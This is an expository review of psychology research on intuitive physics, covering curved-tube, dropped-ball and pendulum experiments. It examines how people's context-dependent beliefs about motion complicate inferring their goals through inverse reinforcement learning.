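# How people's intuitive models of physical and causal dynamics change with task and context, and what this does to reward inference

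## What is a dynamics belief, and why does reward inference depend on it?

People act on expectations about how the world will respond to them, such as how far a thrown ball will fly, how soon a car will stop, or which way a cursor will go when the hand moves left. Psychologists study the physical part of these expectations as intuitive physics. Computer scientists and economists encounter the same expectations in reward inference, which means working out what a person wants by watching what the person does. Its main formal version is inverse reinforcement learning. Reward inference needs some account of what the person expected to happen, because the same action can serve different goals under different expectations.

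For example, a ball dropped by someone walking keeps the person's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point of release. The review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes an experiment in which people walked along a straight path and tried to drop a ball onto a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed. They acted on what psychologists call the straight-down belief, that an object released by a moving carrier falls vertically. About half of the people who took a paper-and-pencil version also predicted a vertical fall.

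At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second and a release height of one metre, the ball falls for about 0.45 seconds and lands about 68 centimetres past the target. An observer who sees only the release, knows the physics and assumes the walker does too will conclude that the walker wanted the ball to land there. That goal would be odd, but it is consistent with the movement.

Evidence suggests that the straight-down belief guides people's actions as well as their stated judgments. Krist (2000), in *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, had children aged 6, 8 and 12 drop a ball at a target while moving, without feedback, and judge the best point of release. Most of the 6- and 8-year-olds showed the straight-down belief in their judgments, while most 12-year-olds correctly chose a point before the target. The children who held the belief also dropped the ball later.

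### How a reward and a belief together produce an action

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes a series of choices with uncertain results. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists have built on it. A state s describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of walker and ball. An action a is something the person can do in that state, such as hold on or let go. The dynamics are the rules for how states change, written as T(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s'. The reward R is a number for how much the person values what happens. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. An observer can estimate the policy from behaviour but cannot see the reward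 directly.

A person choosing an action has no direct access to T. What they have is a dynamics belief: the dynamics they act or answer as if they held, whether or not they could state them. Write it B(s'|s,a). A planner scores each action as follows, with the sum running over all next states s':

Q(s,a) = Σ B(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

An action's score is an average over the next states that the person thinks possible, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Each state contributes the reward for getting there plus γV, where V is the value of carrying on from there and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that scales V down because it lies in the future. The policy favours actions with high scores. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the probability of an action grows exponentially with its score, so the person mostly takes the action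 that looks best and sometimes takes one that looks slightly worse. V also depends on the belief B, so a false belief affects the whole plan and not only the next step.

The real dynamics T don't appear in the formula because the person's choice of action depends on their reward and their belief about the dynamics. T determines what happens after they act.

For the ball, this reduces to one equation. Let g be the point the walker wants to hit, v the walking speed and t the time of fall. Let k be 1 for a walker who expects the ball to keep moving forward and 0 for one who expects it to drop straight down. The walker lets go at the point x = g − k·v·t. An observer who measures x, v and t has one equation with two unknowns, g and k. If v·t is 68 centimetres, a walker with k = 0 who wants to hit the mark lets go at the same point as a walker with k = 1 who wants to hit a spot 68 centimetres past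 it.

This ambiguity is worse in larger problems. In a task with ten states and four actions, the policy supplies 30 free numbers, while the reward, the believed transition probabilities and the discount factor together contain 431 by Rawat and Rust's count. Behaviour alone can't determine them all. Economists often resolve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (B = T). Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and for the walkers above it is false about half the time.

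An observer who already knows the reward can instead use behaviour to infer the belief. Anderson and colleagues (2025, cited in Rawat and Rust) did this with professional tennis servers. We can reasonably assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. The server's choices of direction are then evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning, provided the analyst restricts the form that the belief can take. Reward inference methods that allow for false beliefs use the same approach. They first estimate the belief from calibration tasks, whose goals the observer knows, and then use that estimate to interpret what the person does in a target task, where the reward is unknown.

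Even when we know exactly what a person believes about the dynamics, some doubt about their reward remains. Adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it when they leave, with an adjustment for discounting, doesn't change their best policy, so observing them can't show whether the bonus exists. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove this ambiguity. If the person has false beliefs, though, the dynamics they believe in would have to differ. If the experimenter changes the physics and the person doesn't notice, the second set of demonstrations adds little.

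How much a false belief matters depends on whether it changes what the person does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which the demonstrator had an illusion of control and greatly underestimated how random the environment was. The observer's model left this out, so the observer inferred the wrong reward. The error grew with the gap between the demonstrator's policy and the one the observer expected, and was small when the two policies were close. For example, someone who believes that a ball dropped while walking falls straight down will hit the target as well as anyone else if they stand still before dropping it. An observer who assumes this person understands the physics correctly can infer their reward just as well.

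### Law, parameter and representation

Context here means everything about a task except the physical law that governs it, including the wording of the question, the display, the form of the response, the control interface and the goal. A person can draw the path of a falling ball, pick the right path from several animations, or drop a real ball. Gravity is the same in all three cases, but the person's dynamics belief may differ. It can change in three ways.

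The person may apply a different law. For the falling ball, the law could be inertia, the straight-down belief, or the impetus belief, which is that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it on its path and then fades. The law itself changes when someone reasons from inertia in one context and from impetus in another.

People can also have the right rule but the wrong value for a parameter in it, such as the strength of gravity or the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result. A walker who understands inertia but acts as if gravity had half its true strength will expect the ball to take longer to fall, so they will release it about 96 centimetres before the target and it will land 28 centimetres short. Reddy and colleagues found something similar when 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two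 flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The model that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game. A slower game speed also makes forces smaller and motion slower, so even a good fit leaves some doubt about which parameter the players had wrong.

The third possibility is a change in which things the person represents. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, suggest that the mind may keep track of only those objects that are in motion and relevant to the judgment. For example, a walker aiming a ball at a bucket might overlook the edge of a table in the ball's path. The release would be right if the table weren't there, but the ball hits the table. An observer who assumes that the walker took account of everything in the room may conclude that the walker meant to hit the table. Formally, this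 is a different kind of change, because the person's states leave out something that the observer's states include, and no adjustment of gravity or delay can add it.

Whether a belief counts as a law or a parameter depends on how the observer writes the model. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which presents a method for inferring an animal's or person's internal model from how they forage, separates false beliefs about a task's parameters from false beliefs about its structure. An animal may, for example, treat two independent sources of food as linked, or expect fixed rates of reward to drift. The method can test for such beliefs only if the candidate models include them. In the release formula above, the choice between inertia and straight-down looks like a parameter because k is a number. If the observer removes k and estimates only gravity, a walker who lets go directly above the target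 will seem to believe that the ball reaches the floor instantly, which requires infinite gravity. That belief would explain the one drop but would be useless for predicting how the same person throws a ball to a friend.

### Belief sharing and calibration transfer

Methods that estimate a dynamics belief and then put it to use rely on two assumptions about stability, which are easy to run together.

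Belief sharing is the assumption that one dynamics belief lies behind a person's behaviour in all the tasks that the observer analyses together. If the beliefs in tasks 1 to n are B₁ to Bₙ, it requires B₁ = B₂ = … = Bₙ. Reddy and colleagues state this assumption for their training tasks. Each task has its own reward, but "all tasks share the same internal dynamics". They pool tasks because, whatever a person does in a single task, the data fit a belief that every action leads straight to the best possible next state. In a navigation task, this would be the belief that every key press takes the person to the destination. Adding tasks with other destinations rules this out, because the same belief must then explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

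Calibration transfer is the assumption that a dynamics belief estimated on calibration tasks also holds in the target task. It differs from belief sharing, which concerns pooling data to estimate the belief.

Belief sharing and calibration transfer can each fail without the other. If a player holds one belief through five calibration games with a joystick and a different one when the target task uses a steering wheel, belief sharing holds across the five games but calibration transfer fails. A method with a single calibration task has nothing to pool, so it doesn't need belief sharing at that stage, but it still depends on transfer. If belief sharing fails among the calibration tasks, the pooled estimate can fail to describe the person's belief in any of them. For example, pooling equal numbers of straight-down and inertial drops from one walker gives an estimate of k near 0.5. Using that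 estimate in a target task puts the inferred goal about 34 centimetres off, whichever of the two beliefs the walker uses there.

Neither assumption requires the belief to be correct. Suppose a walker always expects the ball to fall straight down. In calibration, the observer watches a few drops at a marked target and estimates k = 0. When the walker then aims at an unmarked spot, the observer correctly infers that the goal is directly below the point of release, even though the ball lands somewhere else. If the walker instead uses the straight-down belief in calibration but correctly accounts for inertia in the target task, the observer still applies k = 0 and places the goal 68 centimetres short of the true one.

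Reddy and colleagues defend assuming a stable belief in cases such as operating a robot remotely, where the user has had some practice with the system but still finds it hard to control. That is plausible, but the argument concerns one person using one system over time. The tasks in their Lunar Lander study had different landing sites but the same thrusters and physics. The study doesn't test whether a belief survives a change of wording, display or interface.

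### Two traditions in the study of intuitive physics

Psychologists disagree about what people's physical beliefs are like, partly because they have set people different tasks. One tradition, influential since about 1980, stresses misconceptions. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed people drawings of curved tubes and asked them to draw a ball's path after it left the tube. Many drew a curved path, although the ball would go straight. The researchers proposed that people hold a theory of motion close to pre-Newtonian impetus theories. If so, B differs systematically from T in its laws.

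Researchers in the other tradition stress how well people handle everyday physics. People stack dishes, pour water and catch balls, and their predictions in realistic scenes are often close to what happens. Smith and colleagues explain this by an "Intuitive Physics Engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. It takes a description of the scene and simulates it forward in small steps, using roughly correct principles. It produces a range of possible outcomes because people are unsure both of what they see and of how events such as collisions will turn out. On the noisy-Newton account, the laws in this mental simulation are roughly Newton's, so B has about the same laws as T and differs mainly in its uncertainty.

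Smith and colleagues accept that people have these misconceptions, but point out that the experiments that find them typically use abstract diagrams or ask for explanations. They suggest that people may answer such questions with a separate cognitive system. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* likewise attributes the inconsistency to people having several systems of physical knowledge, with the task determining which they use. The walkers who let go above the target do not fit a neat division between diagrams and action, since they were holding a real ball. But if the proposal is even partly right, an observer who calibrates on a person's drawings may end up with the wrong B for how that person throws, even if it fits the drawings well.

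## Do wording, familiarity and visible motion change the physics people apply?

Most of the classic evidence on intuitive physics came from tests that asked people to complete a diagram showing how an object would move. Psychologists then changed the wording, the objects or the display but kept the physical law the same, and many people's answers changed.

### Drawing the path

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw how an object would move in several situations. Over half showed misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reports that of the 47 students, 15 had no formal physics education, 22 had taken one high school course and 10 had finished at least one college course. The diagrams showed balls moving along curves, and the students had to draw each ball's path once nothing held it to its curve.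 The correct path is always a straight line, but 33% of students drew a curve when the ball left a tube bent into a C. For a tube coiled into a spiral, 51% did, as Cooke and Breedin (1994) note in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*. Under Newton's laws the number of turns makes no difference, so the gap between the two tubes is a small context effect.

The figure for the spiral is higher than average. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) average the results of five papers, including the one that reported the spiral figure, and find that about 36% of answers were curved, or 49% among people with no formal physics education.

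McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, argued that people have a well-developed, pre-Newtonian theory of motion that comes from experience. He had 13 people think aloud while they solved motion problems, then interviewed them at length. He judged that 11 of them held the impetus belief, which is that a force inside a moving object keeps it going, and the object slows and stops as that force runs out. On this view, a ball that goes round a spiral tube picks up a curved impetus and keeps curving for a while after it leaves. In Newton's account there is no such force, and the ball curves inside the tube because the wall pushes it sideways, which stops when the ball leaves.

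In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green found a related error in people's predictions about a pendulum. The weight stops for an instant at the end of its swing, so if someone cuts the string at that moment, the weight drops straight down. About a third of the participants expected it to follow a parabola, like a thrown ball, as if it still had some of its swinging motion.

Expecting a carried ball to drop straight down looks like the opposite mistake to drawing a curved path out of a tube, since it leaves out a motion the ball has rather than adding one it lacks. The impetus belief can explain both errors if people think a carried object has no impetus of its own because it has not itself been pushed. The walkers who missed their target were in a 1983 study by McCloskey, Washburn and Felch, in which about half of people made the straight-down error, both when walking and on paper. Cooke and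 Breedin cite a lower figure, 36%, for a ball dropped from an aeroplane.

Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, compared pushed and carried objects with the same ball and drop height. Children predicted where the ball would land if it rolled off a table and if it dropped from a moving model train. Preschool and kindergarten children generally expected it to fall straight down in both cases. Older children more often recognized that the ball would keep moving forward when it rolled off the table than when it fell from the train. In the release formula g = x + k·v·t, their k was closer to 1 for the table and closer to 0 for the train. An observer who estimated k from the table task and then watched such a child drop the ball from the train could misjudge the child's target by the whole distance the ball travels forward.

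These errors can become more common with age before they decline. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) had children aged 4 to 12 and college students draw the path an object would take out of a curved tube. The preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the college students, and the school-aged children did worse than either. Michele Vicovaro's review, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, describes the researchers' suggestion that children learn a sensible rule, that objects keep moving as they were, and then overextend it to curved motion.

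### Water, bullets and balls

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, suspected that people would do better on a problem that reminded them of something they had seen. They showed 80 University of Michigan students a clear plastic tube that made one and a half turns and lay flat on a board. Each student drew the path that a ball bearing would take out of the tube, and the path that water would take if a hose fed the other end. Half drew the ball's path first and half the water's. A drawing counted as correct if the path left the tube in the right direction and bent by no more than 10 degrees. Fifty-three students drew the water's path correctly, and 31 drew the ball's path correctly.

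Because every student answered both questions, we can also see how many individuals switched, which separate groups would never show. The paper gives enough counts to work out all four combinations:

| | Right about the ball | Wrong about the ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the water** | 25 | 28 |
| **Wrong about the water** | 6 | 21 |

So 34 of the 80 students got one problem right and the other wrong. Some of this will be guesswork or untidy drawing, but if the two problems were equally hard, chance errors should have split these students about evenly between the two possible patterns, and the actual split was 28 to 6.

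Solving the water problem first didn't clearly help. Among students who got the water problem right, 58% of those who did it first also got the ball problem right, compared with 37% of those who started with the ball. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of only 26 and 27, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A second experiment, with 81 women, added another familiar problem, about a bullet fired from a rifle with a curved barrel. (In a pilot study, many people insisted that they had seen such rifles used in cartoons and films.) Of the women who solved both familiar problems before seeing the ball problem, 11 of 21 (52%) also got the ball right, compared with 17 of 30 (57%) among those who started with the ball and then solved both familiar problems. This experiment therefore showed no sign that solving familiar problems first helped.

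When the experimenters asked why the paths differed, some women pointed out that the rifle barrel made only one turn. Others said that a liquid wouldn't pick up curved momentum as a ball does, or that a bullet moved too fast to pick it up. One woman, who had taken two years of high school physics and got As, said that bullets always go straight and that water does too, however twisted the hose, but she pictured the ball following the tube round.

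Kaiser and colleagues propose that people answer such questions by first looking for a specific experience that fits. If they find none, they fall back on general ideas about motion, which are often wrong. On this account, the students who were right about the water may have relied on what they knew about hoses without applying any law of motion. That would also explain the lack of transfer, because the water and the ball have only the underlying law in common. Vicovaro's review describes a similar contrast that Masin and colleagues found in 2014. Their participants intuitively understood how a lever balances but had a poor grasp of how hydraulic pressures balance, although the two laws have the same form. Masin's group suggested that people learn about levers on seesaws and have no comparable experience with hydraulics.

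Kaiser and colleagues doubt the simpler explanation that people apply one set of faulty principles to every problem, and that these principles include speed, material and the amount of curve. They argue that it would be quite a coincidence if the familiar problems they picked were the ones that called on the more accurate principles.

The two explanations have different consequences for reward inference. Someone who thinks that balls keep curving after they leave the tube, but liquids don't, has a single dynamics belief that covers both materials. An observer can include the material in the state s, and belief sharing holds. Calibration transfer can still fail if the observer calibrates only on water. Suppose the person must place a cup to catch the ball after it has travelled 10 centimetres from the mouth of the tube. If they expect it to stay on a curve with a radius of 12.5 centimetres,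 roughly that of the Michigan tube, they will put the cup almost 4 centimetres to one side of the ball's real path. An observer who assumes they expect a straight path will conclude that they wanted the ball to miss.

That problem can at least be fixed by calibrating on balls as well. If the answer depends instead on which memory a question brings to mind, material is only one cue among many, and the observer has no list of the others. Experiments that swap water for a ball can't separate these possibilities, even when only the description changes. Jennings and Davies describe a study by Catrambone and colleagues (1995) in which people looked at the spiral on paper and predicted a straight path when the experimenters called it a hose with water in it, but still made mistakes about the ball and tube. Changing the description also changed the material that people had in mind. A cleaner test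 keeps the ball and the tube and changes only how people see them.

### Watching it happen

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) asked adults to choose the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube, using either still pictures or animations. The adults chose correctly more often with the animations. *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991) reports the same pattern across most of the situations that McCloskey's group had studied. People made the familiar errors on paper, but when they watched animations of those errors, they found them odd and picked out the natural motion as correct.

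The pendulum suggests one reason. People will say that a stationary object falls straight down when released. But a still drawing of a pendulum suggests motion, so it is hard to see that the weight is stationary at the end of its swing. In an animation, the swing visibly ends before the fall begins. Proffitt and Kaiser conclude that people who get the drawing wrong have trouble working out what state the weight is in. If so, they may be applying the right law to the wrong starting state, in which case an observer would be wrong to infer from their answers that they believe a faulty law.

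Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation brings out accurate intuitions only when a single dimension of information matters to the outcome. The advantage also disappears when the display removes or degrades the information in the motion. This fits Proffitt and Gilden's (1989) theory, in *Understanding natural dynamics*, that people can use only one salient dimension when they judge how a physical system will behave, and don't combine several into a new quantity.

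For example, a dropped top falls the same way whether or not it is spinning, because its path depends only on the position of its centre of mass. If the top stands on a pedestal, its spin, shape and distribution of mass all matter. It falls over if it isn't spinning and moves slowly round in a circle if it is. Physicists call the first case particle motion and the second extended-body motion. According to the theory, people are good at the first and poor at the second.

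Proffitt and Kaiser describe a test in which observers judged animations of a spinning satellite made of solar panels. When the panels open, the satellite should spin more slowly, as a skater does with outstretched arms. Observers rejected only the animations in which the satellite stopped spinning or reversed direction. They accepted the correct slowing, two incorrect amounts of slowing, no change in speed, and an increase in speed. They were similarly undiscriminating when the panels closed.

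The same limit appears without animation. University students were nearly perfect at questions about floating objects that involved one property at a time, such as which of two objects of different weight displaces more water. They performed at chance when asked what happens to the water level in a fish tank if someone takes a heavy bolt out of a toy boat and drops it into the water. The level falls, because the bolt displaces its own weight of water while it is in the boat but only its own volume once it sinks. Most students thought the level would stay the same.

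The theory predicts where animation should help, but some results don't fit it well. A ball that falls from a moving carrier is particle motion, so people should judge it correctly when they watch it. But according to Vicovaro's review, when McCloskey, Washburn and Felch showed people videos and animations of such a fall, about half reported that the ball went straight down. *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* cites the 1992 animation experiments as evidence for the opposite, that the fall looks natural to adults only if it follows a parabola.

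Both can be true because the questions differ. If the carrier keeps its speed, the ball stays directly beneath it while falling. Someone who watches the ball's position relative to the carrier may therefore find the parabola natural and still describe it as a vertical drop. McCloskey and his colleagues similarly proposed that the moving carrier distorts how people see the ball's path, and that this may produce the belief that the ball falls straight down.

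The results for curved paths conflict more directly. In an experiment by McCloskey and Kohl (1983), which Jennings and Davies summarise, one group saw a still diagram, another saw a ball circling on a screen, and a third saw the ball leave its circle along correct and curved paths. The groups did not differ significantly. So the benefit of animation for this problem may depend on details of the display that nobody has identified.

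Recognising a motion is also different from predicting one. Someone watching an animation of a complete path sees the outcome and only has to decide whether it looks right, while someone about to act has to predict the outcome. In the pendulum study in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, people's drawings were still wrong even when they had watched the pendulum swing up to the moment of the cut. A person who rejects a false animation may therefore still plan with the false belief, so an observer interpreting that person's plans should calibrate on predictions.

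Imagining motion can help people make predictions. Vicovaro's review reports an experiment by Huber and Krist (2004) with two versions of a task. In both versions, people estimated how long a sphere would take to reach the ground after rolling off a raised surface, which depends on the height and not on the sphere's horizontal speed. When the task let people picture the fall, they used the height alone. In a static version, where their eye movements suggested that they weren't picturing the fall, the horizontal speed affected their estimates.

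### One theory or many pieces?

If McCloskey is right that people hold a general theory, features irrelevant to the theory shouldn't affect their answers. Cooke and Breedin based their experiments on this reasoning. In the first experiment, 60 people worked through four situations: a ball in a coiled tube, a ball rolling off a cliff, a weight cut from a pendulum, and a rocket firing its engine in space. Each situation came in three versions. For the tube, one version added a straight section at the start, and another turned the drawing so that the exit pointed down the page. Half of the participants drew the path, and the rest chose it from four alternatives. Half saw still diagrams and half saw movement, which stopped before the path began for those who had to draw it.

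In Cooke and Breedin's two experiments, features of the display and of the response affected both the paths people gave and their explanations. In a later reply to criticism, they summarised the other main result, which was that people expressed the impetus theory rarely and inconsistently, and that doing so was unrelated to how well they performed. They concluded that people put an answer together on the spot from cues in the problem and whatever relevant knowledge they have, some of it correct.

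Ranney (1994), in *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, accepted that the data add to the evidence for context-specific answers but thought the conclusions went too far. He criticised vague theory, test items that could not distinguish one belief from another, imprecise measures of people's different ideas, and data averaged too coarsely. The last point matters most for belief sharing. If half of a group's answers follow the impetus belief, half of the people may hold it all the time, or everyone may use it half the time. In the first case, each person has one belief, so an observer can safely calibrate to each person separately.

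The counts from the Michigan tube suggest that individuals do switch, although two questions per person are weak evidence. Cooke and Breedin also denied that their proposal conflicts with consistency over time. Someone who builds an answer afresh can build the same one whenever the cues are the same. An observer who repeats a calibration task and gets a stable answer therefore learns little about how the person will respond to a task that looks different.

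Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, gave the best-known account of what people might build such answers from. According to Vicovaro's review, he proposed that intuitive physics consists of many small, loosely connected pieces of knowledge, called phenomenological primitives or p-prims, each tied to a few kinds of situation. One p-prim is the idea that an object moves in the direction of the force on it, at a speed proportional to that force. Yates and colleagues (1988) went further and proposed that people store isolated prototypes of physical situations, and that the features that stand out in a problem determine which prototype they use. Researchers also disagree about whether the impetus belief is an implicit theory or a heuristic (Hubbard, 2022).

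Stella Vosniadou, a psychologist who studies how children's concepts change, argues that children's ideas are more coherent than diSessa allows. In 2002 she and Christos Ioannides published a study in which they showed Greek children, from preschool to secondary school, pictures of objects and asked whether there was a force on each object. They then classified each child's full set of answers using a small number of meanings of force. Some children treated force as something inside big or heavy objects, some as something objects acquire when they move, and some as a push or a pull. Most children fitted one of these meanings or a recognised combination, which suggested that each child had a fairly consistent idea of force that changed with age.

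DiSessa and two colleagues tried a close version of the study with American students and could not reproduce that consistency. They then asked about more situations and counted more of what the students said as part of the meaning of force. Students' answers varied systematically with features that the original categories left out, and even students who seemed to share a meaning reasoned differently in the new situations. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a researcher has to ask before calling a set of answers coherent, and neither side thinks the answers are random. Language may also have contributed, since the ordinary Greek word for force, *dynami*, also means strength.

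Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, offers a reason why people's separate ideas about motion might never become consistent. People reconcile conflicting ideas only when they hold them in working memory together, and working memory is very small. No background process reconciles ideas in long-term memory. Two incompatible ideas about motion can therefore coexist for years if no situation calls for both.

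Tests given to physics students before and after ordinary teaching show similar unevenness. Both the initial scores and the gains varied considerably between categories of motion problem. This would be surprising if each student had started with one theory and the course had replaced it with another, though some categories may have had more class time.

For reward inference, the dispute matters because its answer determines how closely the calibration task must resemble the target task. If a person has a general theory, even a false one, a few well-chosen problems would reveal how they expect most objects to move. If their knowledge is in pieces, the observer has to calibrate on tasks that draw on the same piece as the target task. Vosniadou's results are encouraging for tasks within a narrow set of questions, but diSessa's suggest that people's consistency may not extend to a wider set.

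### Does realism remove the errors?

Many of the results above suggest that people's intuitive physics is more accurate when the task is more like real life. If so, an observer could calibrate in realistic conditions and expect people's beliefs to be close to the true dynamics. Vicovaro's review finds that realism and accuracy do tend to go together. For example, when a moving object hits a stationary one, people often overlook the force that the struck object exerts back. They overlook it less when the animation shows solid spheres that look made of real materials, perhaps because a dense, heavy object reminds them of things that bounce off walls.

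But the review also describes errors that persist when problems are presented realistically. A ball begins to slow down as soon as it leaves the thrower's hand. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people expect it to keep speeding up until about a third of the way along its path. People made this error with both still pictures and animations. As one possible explanation, Hecht and Bertamini consider that people attribute the thrower's intentions to the ball, or feel that they still have some power over it while it is close. Rohrer found a similar error with balls on curved ramps. Without friction, a ball's speed depends on how far it has dropped, but people think it depends on how steep the ramp is at that point. Most also judged animations that followed this false rule more natural than correct ones.

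The belief that heavy things fall much faster than light ones persists across the widest range of conditions. People express it both on paper and about real objects they can handle. Vicovaro and colleagues showed people life-size simulations of wooden and polystyrene spheres falling about two metres. Viewers accepted impossibly fast falls as natural for wood and impossibly slow ones as natural for polystyrene. Air resistance does make heavier objects fall slightly faster, so the belief has some basis, but mass still affected people's judgments when the simulations included air resistance. The same experiments weaken older evidence that animation improves people's judgments. In 1976 Shanon found that people who wrongly believed objects fall at a constant speed chose accelerating falls as natural when they saw them on video, but Vicovaro's participants rated constant-speed falls about as natural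 as accelerating ones.

Physical experience doesn't reliably help either. Hecht (2015) showed people pictures of upright rods and asked which would fall over faster and which would be easier to balance, hoping that the second question would draw on their physical experience. Two rods that differ only in weight fall equally fast and are equally easy to balance. People did worse on the balancing question. Slightly over 70% thought the heavier rod would be harder to balance, while slightly over 40% thought it would fall faster.

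Vicovaro concludes that realism alone doesn't determine accuracy, and that nobody yet knows when people will apply correct knowledge instead of a faulty rule of thumb. For reward inference, a belief's consistency across settings matters more than its accuracy. The belief about heavy objects is wrong on paper, on video and with an object in the hand, so an observer who measures it in one of these settings has a fair chance of predicting the person's judgments in the others. The curved-tube belief is often absent when the tube carries water, and sometimes when people see the ball move, so an observer who measures it on paper learns much less about what the person will expect elsewhere.

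## Does the same person use different physics to draw, catch and release?

To test whether one person holds different beliefs about dynamics in different tasks, researchers have to keep the person and the physical problem the same and change only the task. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) did this in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*. They used the problem from Caramazza, McCloskey and Green's drawing study, in which a pendulum's cord is cut and the ball comes off.

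### One pendulum, three tasks

Thirty-five students at UC San Diego took part. The researchers excluded three whose answers barely changed between kinds of trial and analysed the other 32. On a computer screen, a ball swung on a cord, reaching 35 degrees from the vertical on each side and completing a full swing every 2.5 seconds.

In the catching task, the computer cut the cord, and a picture of a knife showed in advance where this would happen. The student used the mouse to slide a bucket to where the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the student clicked to cut the cord. Each task had 48 kinds of trial, and students did each kind five times. The researchers matched the trials so that the bucket in a releasing trial was where the ball landed in the corresponding catching trial.

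Apart from one practice trial per task, the screen hid the ball's fall and showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. This matters because a student who could watch every fall might learn where to put the bucket by trial and error. In his doctoral thesis, *Principles Underlying Human Physical Prediction*, Smith (2015) tested whether students learned from the hits and misses alone. Over 240 trials, the average error shrank by an estimated 0.66 centimetres in catching and 0.25 centimetres in releasing, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

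After both games, the students were given four diagrams of the pendulum at different points in its swing, and on each they drew the path they thought the ball would take if the cord were cut there. The researchers extended each drawn path with a straight line or a parabola and noted where it crossed the three heights at which the bucket had stood. The four drawings therefore gave 12 positions where the student would have put the bucket if they had relied on the drawings.

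### The Newtonian model and its rivals

The researchers' model has two parts. One is a forward model, which takes the moment of release and gives the place where the person expects the ball to land. It plays the role of the dynamics belief B. In the Newtonian version, the ball starts with the position (x₀, y₀) and velocity (v_x, v_y) that it had on the cord, and t seconds later it is at

x(t) = x₀ + v_x·t

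y(t) = y₀ + v_y·t − ½gt²

A flat screen doesn't show how far away a pendulum is meant to be, and misjudging its distance has the same effect on these equations as misjudging gravity. The researchers therefore let the strength of gravity, g, take whatever value best fitted the students' responses.

The other part turns the expected landing place into a response. For catching, it puts the bucket there, with a random error that grows with the height of the fall. For releasing, it finds the period during which a cut would send the ball into the bucket and times the cut for the middle of that period, with a random error. The forward model, including the value of g, is the same for both tasks.

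Four rival models keep the second part but replace Newton's equations with a heuristic. In the straight-down model, the ball drops vertically. In the outward model, it flies off roughly along the line of the cord. In the angled model, it travels in a straight line whose angle depends on the angle of the cord and on whether the ball was swinging up or down. In the impetus model, it continues along the arc for a fixed distance and then falls vertically.

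The Newtonian model's predictions correlated with the students' average responses at r = 0.988 for catching and r = 0.998 for releasing. Any sensible model would have correlated highly, because the landing places differed a lot between trials. The correct answers alone correlated with the responses at 0.969 and 0.989. Predicting mistakes is a harder test. The students' deviations from the correct answers correlated with the model's deviations at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing.

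All four rival models scored worse than the Newtonian one on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes models for fitting poorly and for using more adjustable parameters. The angled model scored 2,981 points worse, the impetus model 3,345 points worse, and the outward and straight-down models each more than 14,000 points worse.

This is good evidence that people expected the ball's path to bend as it fell, but weaker evidence that they had the physics right in every detail. None of the rival models produces a path like a thrown ball's, partly because adding a curve to the straight-line model would make it the same as the Newtonian one. The Newtonian model's gravity was also free to differ from the value the computer used, so the students may have had the right law but the wrong value for gravity.

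### How the drawings differed

The landing places in the drawings correlated equally well with the Newtonian model's predictions and with the correct answers (r = 0.946), so this correlation does not favor the model. The errors in the drawings correlated negatively with those the model predicted (r = −0.41). When the model predicted a landing place on one side of the true one, the drawings tended to put it on the other.

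Raters who didn't know the hypothesis sorted each student's drawings by the kind of path they showed. Seven of the 32 students drew paths roughly consistent with Newtonian physics, and only two of those were right in all four diagrams. But in catching and releasing, the Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32. The paper's counts for individual students show how little the two classifications had to do with each other:

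| Paths the student drew | Newtonian model fits catches and releases best | A heuristic fits them best |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly Newtonian** | 5 | 2 |
| **Matched a heuristic** | 14 | 1 |
| **No clear pattern** | 5 | 5 |

An observer who used the drawings as a calibration task would have attributed a straight-line heuristic to 15 of the students, but 14 of those 15 caught and released the ball as if they expected a Newtonian path. The other student's catches and releases matched a different heuristic from the one in their drawings. None of the eight students in the right-hand column drew the paths predicted by the heuristic that best fitted their catches and releases.

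The classification of those eight is also less certain than it looks. The impetus model fitted five of them best, and for four of those five the Newtonian model came second. Smith's thesis did not include the impetus model, which is why it counts 28 Newtonians instead of 24. The thesis also reports that the people who fitted a rival model better than the Newtonian one did so by only a small margin.

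The landing places in a student's drawings correlated with the same student's catches at only 0.17 on average, which is too weak to be reliable. A single catch correlated at 0.52 with the average of the student's other four catches in the same situation. So students were fairly consistent within the catching task, but much less consistent between catching and drawing.

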